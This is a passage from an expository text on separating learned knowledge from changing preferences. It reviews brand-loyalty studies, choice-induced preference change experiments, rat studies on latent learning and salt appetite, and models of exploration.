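Their remedy is to calculate the likely starting point from the household's own tastes and inertia. Suppose a household buys A 90 per cent of the time if it last bought A, and 30 per cent of the time if it last bought B. If x is the long-run probability that its last purchase was A, then

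x = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x)

so x is 0.75. The analyst doesn't know these percentages in advance, so the method estimates them together with the starting brand, and also allows for changing prices.

Simonov and colleagues applied the method to the margarine records that Dubé and colleagues had used and to a separate six-year panel. They conclude that the earlier work underestimated brand loyalty by more than half. Their result strengthens the case that past purchases affect later ones, but the correction assumes that households had already settled into a long-run pattern when the record began. That assumption is reasonable for an established margarine, but not for a new detergent that people are still learning about.

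### When people consume what they didn't choose

When people receive a product they did not choose, an analyst can see how consuming it affects them. This happens when car-rental companies run out of small cars and give customers free upgrades. If a customer books a compact, receives a larger car and then books a larger car next time, her earlier choice can't explain the change. An analysis of repeat rentals used these mismatches and found true state dependence, but also found that conventional methods may exaggerate it.

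The mismatch helps separate the effect of driving the larger car from a lasting preference for large cars, but it doesn't by itself show why the drive had an effect. The customer may have discovered how comfortable a larger car is, or she may have grown used to the comfort and now find a compact harder to bear. Records of several upgrades would help show which. If the first affected her bookings and the fifth did not, learning would be the more natural explanation.

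Moving to a new city creates a similar gap between people's past and their present choices. A newcomer sees the same shelves and prices as her neighbours but may have grown up with different brands. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010) use the places where consumers have lived to isolate the effect of past experience, and find that differences in brand preferences explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in market shares. Here too, experience may have given the newcomer a taste for her old brand or only better knowledge of it.

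### How much loyalty the data require

Most of these estimates depend on a particular formula for utility. Gary Chamberlain showed in the 1980s that every test for state dependence requires assumptions. An analyst can always divide people into so many types, each with its own fixed pattern of choices, that past purchases don't help explain later ones. Keane doesn't find this troubling, since researchers in every field have to assume something before they can learn from data. Even so, it is useful to know how much of a result comes from the assumptions.

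In *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) define loyalty by what a shopper would do after different past purchases, without assuming a formula for utility. A shopper is loyal to brand A on a given occasion if she would buy A if she had bought it last time, but would buy something else if she had last bought another brand. Nobody can observe both cases, because she had only one last purchase. Kong and colleagues prove that choices alone are always compatible with no loyalty, since each shopper might have made the same choice whatever she had bought before.

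One way to rule this out is to assume *stationarity*, which here means that the proportion of people who would respond in each way stays the same over time. Suppose Ann buys coffee A, then A, then B, while Ben buys A, then B, then B. Both choose B on the third occasion, so neither would have chosen A then regardless of their last purchase. Under stationarity, the same must be true on the second occasion. Ann chose A on that occasion after buying A, so she must have been loyal, meaning she would have chosen B if she had last bought B. By the same assumption, one of the two must also have been loyal on the third occasion. Ann had last bought A and chose B, so the loyal one must be Ben, and half of this population is loyal each time.

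Kong and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight kinds of product, including coffee, mayonnaise and deodorant, using purchases from 2004 to 2007. They assumed stationarity and that past prices affect today's choice only through the last purchase. They also assumed that people who chose a brand last time are at least as inclined towards it now as people who didn't. Across the eight categories, at least 10.8 per cent and at most 72.2 per cent of consumers were loyal to the leading brand. The range is wide, but it excludes both no loyalty and universal loyalty. Keane's doubts about past prices apply to this study too, because shoppers may remember what they paid.

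Kong and colleagues argue that stationarity also excludes Bayesian learning, which should change people's responses as they gain experience. Without stationarity, learning could explain Ann's and Ben's records even if neither had any habit or loyalty. Ann could have preferred A on the second occasion and then discovered that she likes B better, while Ben made the same discovery one purchase earlier. Stationarity excludes this explanation only because the share of people who would choose A regardless falls from half to zero.

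The assumption is more plausible for coffee than for a new product, and Kong and colleagues deliberately chose established categories. Their statistical tests mostly did not reject their assumptions, though toothbrushes were an exception. Stationarity can also hold while people keep learning, if they forget too. A population of forgetful shoppers could have the same mixture of responses every year, and many of them would count as loyal because they buy the brand they remember best.

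## Whether choosing something makes people like it more

A household that buys a new juice also drinks it, so shopping records can't easily separate the effect of choosing from the effect of tasting. Psychologists have tried to study choosing by itself, usually by asking people to rate two things, choose between them, and rate them again without using either in between. People gain no new experience of the options, so a change in their ratings can look like evidence that choosing changed what they want.

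For more than fifty years, most of these experiments had a flaw that can make stable tastes look like changing ones. Researchers who correct for it still find that choosing affects ratings, though the effect is smaller. But people may learn about their own tastes by choosing, so choosing could change their ratings without changing their tastes.

### Brehm's experiment

Jack Brehm introduced the *free-choice paradigm* in 1956. Participants first rate or rank a set of things, such as posters or music albums. The experimenter picks two that a participant liked about equally, asks her to choose one, and then has her rate everything again. Usually the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists call this the *spreading of alternatives* and measure it by adding the rise to the fall. If Nadia rates two piano studies at 7, chooses the first, and then rates them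 at 8 and 6, the spread is 2.

The standard explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort that Leon Festinger thought people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Nadia's decision conflicts with what she liked about the study she rejected and what she disliked about the one she chose. She can feel better about it by coming to like the chosen study more and the rejected one less. Easy choices should cause less discomfort, and experiments did find less spreading when people chose between something they liked and something they didn't. Researchers later reported similar effects in four-year-olds, capuchin monkeys and people with amnesia.

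### What a choice reveals about existing tastes

Suppose Nadia rates both studies 7, but her true liking is 7.4 for one and 6.6 for the other. Her ratings contain random errors that average out to zero, so if she rates the studies again, her expected ratings are 7.4 and 6.6. If she always chooses the study she likes better, the chosen study's rating should rise by 0.4 and the rejected study's should fall by 0.4. The expected spread is 0.8, even though her tastes never changed.

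If she chooses the better study only 75 per cent of the time, the expected spread is 0.8 when she does and −0.8 when she doesn't. On average it is

0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4

Only if she chose at random would the expected spread be zero.

Chen and Risen raise this objection in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. The experimenter labels items "chosen" and "rejected" by asking the participant which she prefers, and her answer contains information that her first ratings missed. Stable differences between shoppers cause the same problem in purchase records. The objection needs only three assumptions: people's ratings reflect their tastes, their choices at least partly reflect those tastes, and their ratings contain some error.

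An experiment without ratings can have the same flaw. Egan, Santos and Bloom let four-year-olds choose between two of three stickers that they had seemed to like equally. The children then chose between the sticker they had rejected and the third one. They took the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But if a child has stable tastes and prefers the first sticker she chose, A, to the one she rejected, B, she must rank the three stickers ABC, ACB or CAB. B comes before C only in ABC. If the three orders are equally likely, she should take B about a third of the time, which is close to what the children did.

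Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated Brehm's procedure with artificial participants whose tastes never changed, and reproduced the main findings of the real experiments. Difficult choices clearly widened the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected items, while easy ones hardly changed it. When both items were attractive, most of the widening came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, most of it came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Dissonance theory also predicts these patterns, because people have little to feel uneasy about when they choose something good or reject something bad. But since the simulation produced the patterns without any change in taste, they are not evidence that dissonance occurred.

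The size of this *artifact* (an apparent effect that the method itself produces) depends on how consistently people choose. Anything that makes them choose more carelessly will reduce the spread, even if it doesn't affect dissonance. Izuma and Murayama therefore warn that the differences older studies found between personality types or cultures may partly reflect differences in random error.

### An error in the proof

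Chen and Risen also gave a proof that stable tastes must produce a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in it. The proof assumes that if someone's first ratings of two items differ by a certain amount, her second ratings will differ by the same amount on average. But a large gap is often partly due to chance, so it tends to shrink in the second ratings.

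In one of their examples, a person's true liking is 1, 2 or 3 for one item and 2, 3 or 4 for the other, and each rating can be wrong by at most one point. If she first rates the items at 0 and 5, her true liking must be 1 and 4, so the expected gap in her second ratings is 3. If she chooses the better item, its lead is expected to shrink by 2 points, which is a spread of −2. If she chooses it only 90 per cent of the time, the average spread is −1.6. Her tastes are stable, yet the expected spread is negative, the opposite of what the proof predicts.

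The objection still holds when the first ratings are equal, as Nadia's were. Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the expected spread is positive in that case if the errors in ratings and choices are independent and equal ratings don't always mean equal liking. When the first ratings differ, the artifact can be positive or negative. They therefore argue that the older experiments are still informative as a group. If those experiments had measured only an artifact, some should have found a negative spread, unless such results went unpublished.

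Chen and Risen's measurements of the artifact in real people weaken that argument. They used items that participants had ranked two places apart, and the artifact was clearly positive in both of their experiments.

### Choosing after the second rating

To measure the artifact, Chen and Risen had some participants choose last. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking and half chose after it. The average spread was 2.20 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 places for the others, who had not yet chosen when they ranked the prints again. Chance could easily have produced this difference.

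Eleven students in the second group later chose the print they had first ranked ninth. By the second ranking, before anyone asked them to choose, this print had gained an average of 3.36 places on the other one. Their choices therefore couldn't have caused the change in rankings, though they helped to identify its direction.

Older studies often compared people who made a choice with a control group who never did, and left out anyone in the first group who chose the item they had ranked lower. When Chen and Risen analysed their data this way, they got a statistically significant effect. Leaving people out of only one group had made the groups differ in their tastes.

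The students in the first experiment made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they chose, so they may have felt little need to justify any single choice. In a second experiment, 100 participants made the important choice knowing that they would get that print. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before ranking the prints a second time and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards. If choosing had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

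The comparison assumes that the late choice reveals as much about people's tastes as the early one. It might not, because participants who choose late have already ranked the items twice. Chen and Risen found that the two groups went against their rankings at similar rates, so the extra ranking probably didn't matter much. The timing of the late choice is a larger problem in a study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, who looked for effects of choice three years after the first session and had participants make the control choices then. Izuma and Murayama point out that nobody knows how such a delay affects random error. Sharot and colleagues also didn't report a significant difference from the control after three years, so the study is weak evidence that the effect lasts.

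The movement in the control group could also come from tastes drifting on their own. Chen and Risen tried to rule this out by asking whether the first ranking helped to predict a choice once the second was known. They concluded that it did, but their figures don't support this. Three of the 31 people whose second ranking still favoured the seventh print chose against that ranking, as did one of the nine whose second ranking had switched to the ninth print. If the first ranking held extra information, people who had switched should have gone against their second ranking more often. With only four such choices, the experiment can't separate random error from drift. It can still test whether choosing adds to the movement, because drift would occur in both groups.

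### Choices that don't depend on taste

Another way to avoid the artifact is to make people believe they have chosen something when they haven't. Sharot and colleagues told participants they would choose between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to read. The display in fact showed only nonsense strings of letters, for two milliseconds. Participants then gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them.

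This *blind choice* can't reveal a taste, so the artifact can't explain the result. But it also leaves out most of what people do when they decide, such as comparing options and weighing reasons. A participant might even think she had unconsciously recognized the place she would enjoy more.

Later experiments with children and monkeys show how hard it is to carry out this design well. Egan and colleagues had children choose without seeing the objects, but then measured their preferences with another blind choice, which couldn't reveal what the children preferred. They gave monkeys the illusion of a choice, but then measured their preferences with ten real choices, each of which could have changed the preference being measured.

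In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked participants to choose between two faces, then gave them the rejected one as if they had chosen it. Participants who didn't notice the swap later rated that face higher, even when they rated faces one at a time. The artifact should have lowered these ratings, because the original choice suggested that they preferred the other face. However, people who miss the swap may have had little preference to begin with, so the effect could be smaller when people have firm tastes.

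In a third design, *implicit choice*, participants never compare the two items of interest. Suppose Nadia rates two studies at 7. The experimenter pairs the first with a study she rated at 9 and the second with one she rated at 4, so she will probably reject the first and choose the second. If she then rates the second higher than the first, an existing preference between them can't easily explain the difference, because the experimenter decided which one to pair with the higher-rated study.

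The researchers who introduced this design left out cases in which participants didn't choose as expected. Izuma and Murayama note that this partly restores the artifact. If Nadia chooses the first study, which she rated 7, over the one she rated 9, she probably likes it more than her rating suggested. Leaving out such cases therefore lowers the average true liking for the remaining rejected items. When the researchers included every case, they still found a significant effect. But people had actually chosen some of the items that this analysis counted as rejected, so it can't show how large the effect is.

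### How large the effect is

To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two conditions by the typical variation between people. The result is called Cohen's *d*, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that corrected for the artifact and got a *d* of 0.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. None of the four reached the usual standard of significance on its own in a two-sided test. An earlier analysis of 18 studies, most of which had not corrected for the artifact, gave a *d* of 0.61.

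In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) drew on far more evidence, combining 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found a *d* of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They also found support for an effect using several methods of analysis, including a Bayesian one, and no evidence that publication bias had produced it.

An effect of 0.40 is about two-thirds of the older estimate. If results in both conditions follow bell curves of the same width, a random result from the choice condition will exceed a random result from the control about 61 per cent of the time. The effect is good evidence that something about choosing affects later ratings, but checks for publication bias are indirect and the studies averaged only about 51 participants each.

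We also can't infer much about any one person from an average effect. Using data from an earlier brain-imaging experiment, Izuma and Murayama calculated that ordinary spreading accounted for only about 28 per cent of the variation between people in the corrected measure. If Nadia's ratings spread by 2 after a choice, most of that could be random error.

### A test with real money

Economists have worried that asking people to choose may change what they prefer. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested this with lotteries that paid real money. They registered their plan and had a journal evaluate it before collecting any data.

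One target lottery offered a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants first chose between this lottery and a slightly worse one, for example one with a top prize of £4.50. Others saw a slightly better alternative, with a top prize of £4.90. Anyone who prefers more money would choose the target in the first case and reject it in the second, so the experimenters could randomise who chose the target without deceiving anyone. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

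Each participant did this for eight targets. The main analysis included the 586 who had always taken the better lottery in the first stage. In the second stage, those who had chosen the targets picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. A separate group who had not seen the targets before picked them an average of 6.06 times.

For four of the targets, between 86 and 98 per cent of people picked the target whether they had previously chosen or rejected it, so there was little room for an increase. The other four were a better test, because only 47 to 72 per cent picked the target. People who had previously chosen it picked it between zero and three percentage points more often than those who had rejected it, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was slightly smaller than the 650 people Alós-Ferrer and Granic had planned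 for, but large enough to detect an effect near 0.40.

Their result counts against the idea that choosing something automatically adds to its appeal, as the constant γ does in the loyalty models of shopping. It is only weak evidence against dissonance, because nobody has to give anything up by choosing a top prize of £4.70 over one of £4.50. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that choices with real trade-offs may have a different effect. Participants also had nothing to learn from the choice, since they could see every prize and probability and could not discover how they felt about risk by preferring more money to less.

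### Three explanations

Dissonance reduction, as usually described, is a kind of reward drift. Nadia liked two studies equally, chose one, felt uneasy, and now likes them differently. Under the other two main explanations, her tastes can stay fixed while her knowledge of them changes.

Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they infer other people's. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who can't recall whether she likes a shampoo but remembers buying it. She assumes she had a good reason and buys it again, but she may be wrong if she has forgotten that it was discounted that day.

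Such an inference can be reasonable. Suppose Nadia finds an old note that she once chose study A over study B, but can't remember why. She thinks A is equally likely to be worth 2 more or 2 less to her than B, and that her choices match her tastes 75 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the note raises her expected preference for A from 0 to +1, just as one good session did when she was trying jazz. But if she remembers every reason for her choice, the note adds nothing. And if the note is wrong and her teacher chose A, she will make the same inference from false evidence.

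The remaining explanation is that people refine uncertain estimates while they decide. Nadia might look quickly at two musical studies and rate both at 7. When she has to choose, she thinks harder, remembers that she dislikes the slow middle section of one, and revises her estimates to 7.4 and 6.6. If she keeps these estimates, her second ratings will spread by 0.8. She has learned something about her taste by thinking about the studies, without playing either one.

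This explanation matters for Chen and Risen's design because the control group, which chooses last, gives its second ranking before comparing the two items closely, while people who choose between the rankings have already compared them. If careful thought makes ratings more accurate, the people who choose between the rankings should show more spreading even if nobody's tastes change. The control group therefore corrects for the information that choices give the experimenter, but it doesn't correct for what people learn about their own tastes by deliberating.

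The explanations make different predictions about when ratings should change and what role memory should play:

| | Dissonance reduction | Inference from past choices | Refinement while deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Taste | Belief about one's taste | Belief about one's taste |
| When ratings spread | After the choice | After the choice | Before the choice |
| Effect of a choice one only believes one made | Spreading | Spreading | None |
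| Effect of forgetting the choice | Spreading may remain | No basis for the inference | Spreading may remain |

A person could do all three, so evidence for one explanation need not exclude the others.

### Changes before the choice

In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) tested when the ratings change. They had 178 people rate 100 snack foods, choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and rate the snacks again. One group chose by clicking on a picture. A second group rated the two snacks side by side before clicking, and a third gave only the two ratings, which served as their choice.

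The ratings had already spread before participants reported their choices. When the ratings spread more, choices were faster, more confident, and more consistent with people's other ratings. Dissonance is supposed to follow a decision, so the timing suggests that at least part of the spreading has another cause. However, the experiment recorded when participants reported a choice, and they could have silently made it earlier, then set the sliders to match.

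Part of the spread had disappeared in the final ratings. This counts slightly against the idea that people had learned what they liked, since they would have no obvious reason to lose that knowledge within minutes. Lee and Holyoak suggest that people temporarily exaggerate differences so that they can decide without endless deliberation. Random error could also contribute. If two snacks are both worth 70 out of 100 to someone who happens to rate them 73 and 67 while choosing, the gap should shrink when she rates them again. Lee and Holyoak report that a statistical artifact cannot account for their data.

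Dissonance and inference can both explain the results of blind choice, but refinement can't, because participants had no real options to think about. Someone who believes she chose Greece over Thailand may feel a need to justify the choice, or may take it as a sign that she prefers Greece. The destinations were presented only as names, so participants could easily revise their guesses about how much they would enjoy each place.

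Evidence about memory is mixed. The study of people with amnesia found spreading even when they couldn't remember their choices. This may not rule out inference from remembered choices, because the study used the original procedure, and Chen and Risen's control group also showed spreading before making a choice. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) cites a 2019 study that found preference changes only after choices that people remembered. Inference predicts this, and refinement might too if people remember best the choices they thought about most.

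### Making tastes agree with choices

Hornsby and Love also start from the idea that people learn about themselves by observing what they do. In their model, each option is a point in a space of attributes, such as a beer's taste and the colour of its label. A person's preference is another point in that space, and she is more likely to choose options close to it. After each choice, her preference point moves in the direction that would have made that choice more likely. She also starts paying more attention to the attributes that set the chosen option apart.

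In one simulation, a person repeatedly chose between two types of beer with similar tastes and different labels. Her preference point began halfway along the scales for taste and label. A few early chance choices moved it towards one type, which made her more likely to choose that type again. After 10,000 choices she strongly preferred it, especially for its label, although neither beer had ever given her more enjoyment than the other.

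Hornsby and Love describe this as learning, but their model contains no fixed taste for the person to learn about. The preference itself changes, so in the terms used here it is reward drift. A person trying to discover a fixed taste would have to be more careful about treating her choices as evidence. If she chose the first beer by accident, inferred that she liked it, and chose it again for that reason, the second choice would give her no new evidence. If she counted it as evidence, she could become certain of a taste she never had.

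In their first experiment, about 1,000 people designed toy robots by choosing features. Each participant then saw a second robot made from the features she had rejected. Both robots turned round to show randomly assigned patterns. Participants tended to like the pattern found only on their own robot most, the pattern on both robots second, and the pattern found only on the other robot least. Because the patterns were random, the original choices couldn't have revealed a taste for them. But the second robot was shown frowning and disliking the participant's design, and she had to reassure her own robot before the patterns appeared, so some of the effect may come from how participants felt about the robots.

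In the second experiment, 953 Americans voted for one of two invented politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether he preferred cats or dogs. The politicians then revealed opposing views on abortion, immigration or trade, again assigned at random. On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the right-wing view, the median answer was 56 among people whose candidate held that view and 39 among those whose candidate held the opposite view. The medians were 82 and 49.5 for people who leaned Republican, and 40 and 31.5 for those who leaned Democratic, though the difference among those who leaned Democratic fell just short of statistical significance.

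The results are hard to explain as people discovering their existing tastes, since voting for a man who likes cats is poor evidence of one's own views on abortion. They fit better with a wish to be consistent, which both dissonance theory and Hornsby and Love's model include. But participants were reminded that this was "your candidate" when they were asked how much they agreed with him, so some may have been showing support for their side without changing their opinions. Others may have had no firm view on trade and adopted the candidate's, which is learning from someone they had some reason to trust.

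### What the data favour

Dissonance has better support from experiments that don't sort people by their choices. In one, participants went through either a severe or a mild initiation to join a group, and those who had the severe one liked the group more. Everyone agreed to take part, so the artifact doesn't arise. Izuma and Murayama mention a study of school leavers who thought less of colleges after those colleges rejected them. The colleges made the decisions, so the rejections couldn't reveal the students' tastes. Both results suggest that people adjust their opinions to their situation, but learning could also explain them. A participant may reason that she must want to join a group if she put up with so much, and a student may take a rejection as a sign that she wouldn't have fitted in.

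In a brain-scanning experiment that used the late-choice control, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, changed in much the same way as people's ratings. This makes it less likely that people were merely reporting their liking differently. But the activity doesn't show whether their tastes changed or only their estimates of those tastes, because either would change how much enjoyment they expect.

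When people choose between familiar things, such as snacks, the timing of the change in liking suggests that refinement explains at least part of it better than dissonance does. Experiments with blind choices and swapped photographs show that believing one has chosen something can also matter, but they don't show whether people's tastes changed or people only inferred what their tastes were. An experimenter could try to distinguish the two by telling people afterwards that they never made the choice. Someone who had only inferred that she would enjoy Greece would then have no reason to keep thinking so, but if her taste had changed, the change could remain.

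## Experiments that separate new knowledge from new wants

A *probe* is a question or deliberate change in conditions to which a learning agent would be expected to respond differently from one whose values are drifting. Telling people that they never made a choice is one example. Experimenters can build probes by changing what an agent needs, what it knows or how many choices it has left, and they can also question people directly.

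### Rats that already knew the maze

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food in the goal box and another never did. A third group found the box empty for ten days, then found food in it on day 11. On day 12 these rats did as well as the group that had always found food, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the 1930 data.

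Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already known the maze's layout but had no reason to use it until the experimenters put food in the goal box. The rats' wants probably hadn't changed, since they were hungry from the start. They needed to learn only one new fact, that the box now held food. An observer who could see the rats running but not the goal box might think that they had learned the whole maze overnight.

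The experiment therefore separates what an agent can do from what it has a reason to do. Nadia's assistant could run a similar test by offering her concert tickets for attempting ten hard studies. If she has been learning, she should succeed at about three, because 0.3 was an accurate estimate of her chances. If her values have drifted, she should succeed at about eight, because she never lost the ability. But a learner who had become too pessimistic about her playing would also do better than she expected. The tickets might also make Nadia practise harder than usual, or make her see hard studies as a chore that deserves a reward.

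Textbooks often overstate what the maze experiments show. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found several persistent errors. One is the claim that these experiments prove beyond doubt that animals can learn without reinforcement. Leaving the maze at the end of a run might have been a small reward. Another error is the claim that a mental map is the only possible explanation.

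### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed the want itself. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rats got a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

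After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. None of the rats had ever been short of sodium. When the salt lever next appeared, this time without salt following it, they went to it at once, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and almost entirely ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active.

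If the lever's appeal had come only from past experience, the rats should have kept avoiding it until they tasted salt again and liked it. Robinson and Berridge delivered the salt only later that day, and the rats' faces then showed far more pleasure than before and less than half as much disgust. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

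Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe similar behaviour in earlier experiments. Rats short of sodium drank a bitter or sour liquid that they had previously had mixed with salt. The liquid now contained no salt, and the rats had tasted none since their sodium fell. In a simple case of the model, where nothing further follows the salt, the pull of a cue is

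r + log κ

Here r is the value the animal has learned from experience, and κ depends on the current state of its body and brain. If r is −2 and κ is 1, the cue has a value of −2 and repels the animal. If κ rises to 100, log κ is 4.6, so the cue's value becomes −2 + 4.6 = 2.6 and it attracts the animal, although r has not changed. An analyst who could pick κ after seeing the behavior could explain any change this way. Robinson and Berridge avoided that problem by causing the change themselves, at a time they chose.

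As with hunger, whether this counts as reward drift depends on how the analyst treats the body. She could say that the rats' reward function had always assigned a high value to salt when the body was short of sodium, and that the injections changed only the rats' situation. Either way, the rats didn't need to learn from experience that salt had become pleasant.

But a new want doesn't always change behavior so quickly. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with experiments in which rats newly short of sodium failed to work for salt until they had tasted it again. Those rats seem to have relied on their memory of how bad it had tasted. A person could do the same. Suppose Nadia stops caring about difficulty in December but keeps choosing hard studies because she remembers enjoying them, and gives them up only after several successes bring her no pleasure. Her choices then change gradually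 and in response to experience, as a learner's would, because she is learning that her taste has changed.

### Giving accurate information

An experimenter can also change what an agent knows without changing what it wants. Suppose Nadia's teacher finds a hard study made up mostly of passages that Nadia already plays well. The assistant tells her, truthfully, that she has an 80 per cent chance of learning it within the hour. If low confidence had put her off hard studies, the expected reward of this one is now 8, and she should pick it over an easy piece 82 per cent of the time. If her values have drifted, she already believed her chances were 80 per cent, so she should still pick the hard study only 27 per cent of the time.

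If she picks the hard study, the odds in favour of learning roughly triple. If she picks the easy piece, they fall to a quarter. These figures assume that she believes the assistant. If there is an even chance that she dismisses the message as encouragement, picking the hard study only doubles the odds, and picking the easy piece lowers them to about five-eighths, which is weak evidence of drift.

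Giving students information can mislead researchers in other ways. A student who already knows her chances will ignore the information whether or not her values have changed. An enthusiastic message may also make difficulty sound more worthwhile, changing a preference it was meant to leave unchanged. As a precaution, researchers can give some randomly chosen students a message with the same tone but no facts about their chances.

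### Goods whose value the experimenter sets

With real goods, nobody can check a person's true tastes. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, avoided this problem by inventing goods and deciding what each was worth. Their 646 online participants spent a small budget each round on "bread", which always earned 65 points a unit, and on ten made-up fruits. Each fruit had a true value between 50 and 80 points, which differed between participants but never changed. At first a participant saw only a guess, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some conditions and 49 in others. Once she had bought a unit, the software showed her the true value. Participants played 10 or 20 rounds and earned a dollar for every 1,000 points.

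Participants often reversed themselves, mainly in the early rounds, taking more of fruit A than fruit B in one round and more of B than A in another. With real fruit, an analyst might have mistaken some of these reversals for changes of taste. Here they had to come from learning, experimenting or mistakes. Mistakes were common. In 21 per cent of choices, participants took a fruit they had already tried when another available one had a higher known value, though the difference was usually small.

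By the end, only 15.9 per cent of those with 10 rounds had tried everything, compared with 50.2 per cent of those with 20. Lack of time does not fully explain why the rest hadn't, since 86 per cent of those in the 20-round condition tried nothing new in the last three rounds. About a third of all participants had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. They could keep making the same choices indefinitely and keep losing money. In round 20, participants earned 95.4 per cent of what they could have earned if they had known their own tastes.

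Someone whose choices are stable may have stopped trying new things, including some she would enjoy. If a friend later persuades her to try a fruit she had been ignoring and she buys it from then on, her choices will seem to change late and suddenly, although her taste was the same throughout.

Participants also became too pessimistic. Their guesses were right on average at the start, but those who overestimated a fruit tended to buy it and learn its true value, while those who underestimated it left it alone. By round 20, the average estimate for an untried fruit was 15.3 points too low.

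The experiment shows that choices can change while tastes stay fixed, but not how often learning explains real changes in choice. Delaney and colleagues designed it so that tastes couldn't drift. They also made learning unusually easy, since one purchase revealed a fruit's exact value. People who try real food get a noisier impression and may forget it.

### Assigning experience at random

People who choose to try jazz probably differ from people who don't. A music school could remove this difference by choosing at random which students take a month of jazz lessons. If the students' expectations are accurate, the martingale condition implies that their average liking for jazz should then rise only if the lessons create a liking.

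The pessimism that Delaney and colleagues found undermines this test. If they had made everyone buy the remaining fruits after round 20, estimates of those fruits would have risen by about 15 points on average, even though nobody's tastes could change. Music students who have avoided jazz for years may have similarly low expectations of it. The school would do better to continue the lessons, because students who were only mistaken should settle on an opinion once they know jazz well, while those whose taste for it grows with exposure may keep liking it more.

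Exposure can also change the preference it is meant to reveal. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) found that rats given strongly salted water for 24 hours later had less appetite for salt. Neither a day without water nor a day of salty food had this effect. The rats may have come to like salt less, or may have learned what drinking it does to them. Either way, a researcher who used a day of salt water to measure the rats' appetite for salt would have changed that appetite.

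### Changing how many choices remain

An agent may choose an option it expects to enjoy less in order to learn something. This is called *exploration*, and it is worthwhile only if the agent can later use what it learned.

Suppose a known option always pays 0.6, and a new one pays either 0.2 or 0.9 with equal odds. One trial reveals which. On average the new option pays 0.55, so an agent with one choice left should take the known one. With ten choices left, it can try the new option once and then stay with whichever is better. Its expected total is

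0.55 + 9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 7.3

compared with 6.0 if it never tries the new option. An agent that has come to prefer the new option for its own sake would take it in both situations. The analyst can therefore announce that the next choice is the last and watch whether the agent goes back to the known option.

*Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) builds a theory around an example of this kind. Alice knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber. Tomorrow she starts a job within walking distance, so this morning she takes the bus to her old one. That day she learns that she will stay at the old job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. Someone who read each choice as a sign of what she enjoys more would conclude that her taste had reversed within hours.

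Cooke describes each of Alice's choices as a pair made up of today's ride and the set of options she will have tomorrow. With b for bus, u for Uber, w for walking and ≻ for "is preferred to", her choices are

(b, {w}) ≻ (u, {w}) and (u, {b, u}) ≻ (b, {b, u})

The value of a pair (today's ride and tomorrow's options) is her expected enjoyment today plus δ times what she expects from her best choice tomorrow, given what today's ride teaches her. The weight δ is how much she cares about tomorrow. Suppose the bus is worth 0.6, Uber is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.9, and δ is 1. If she will walk tomorrow whatever she rides today, the bus is better, at 0.6 against 0.55. If both rides will be available tomorrow, Uber is better, at 0.55 + 0.75 = 1.3 against 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Her best choice today differs between the two cases even though her tastes and beliefs are the same.

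Cooke also shows that an analyst can work out part of what Alice is uncertain about from such reversals alone. Alice can learn about one option by trying another. If she thinks she will feel the same way about all ride services, she can learn whether to use Uber by taking a trip with its rival Lyft.

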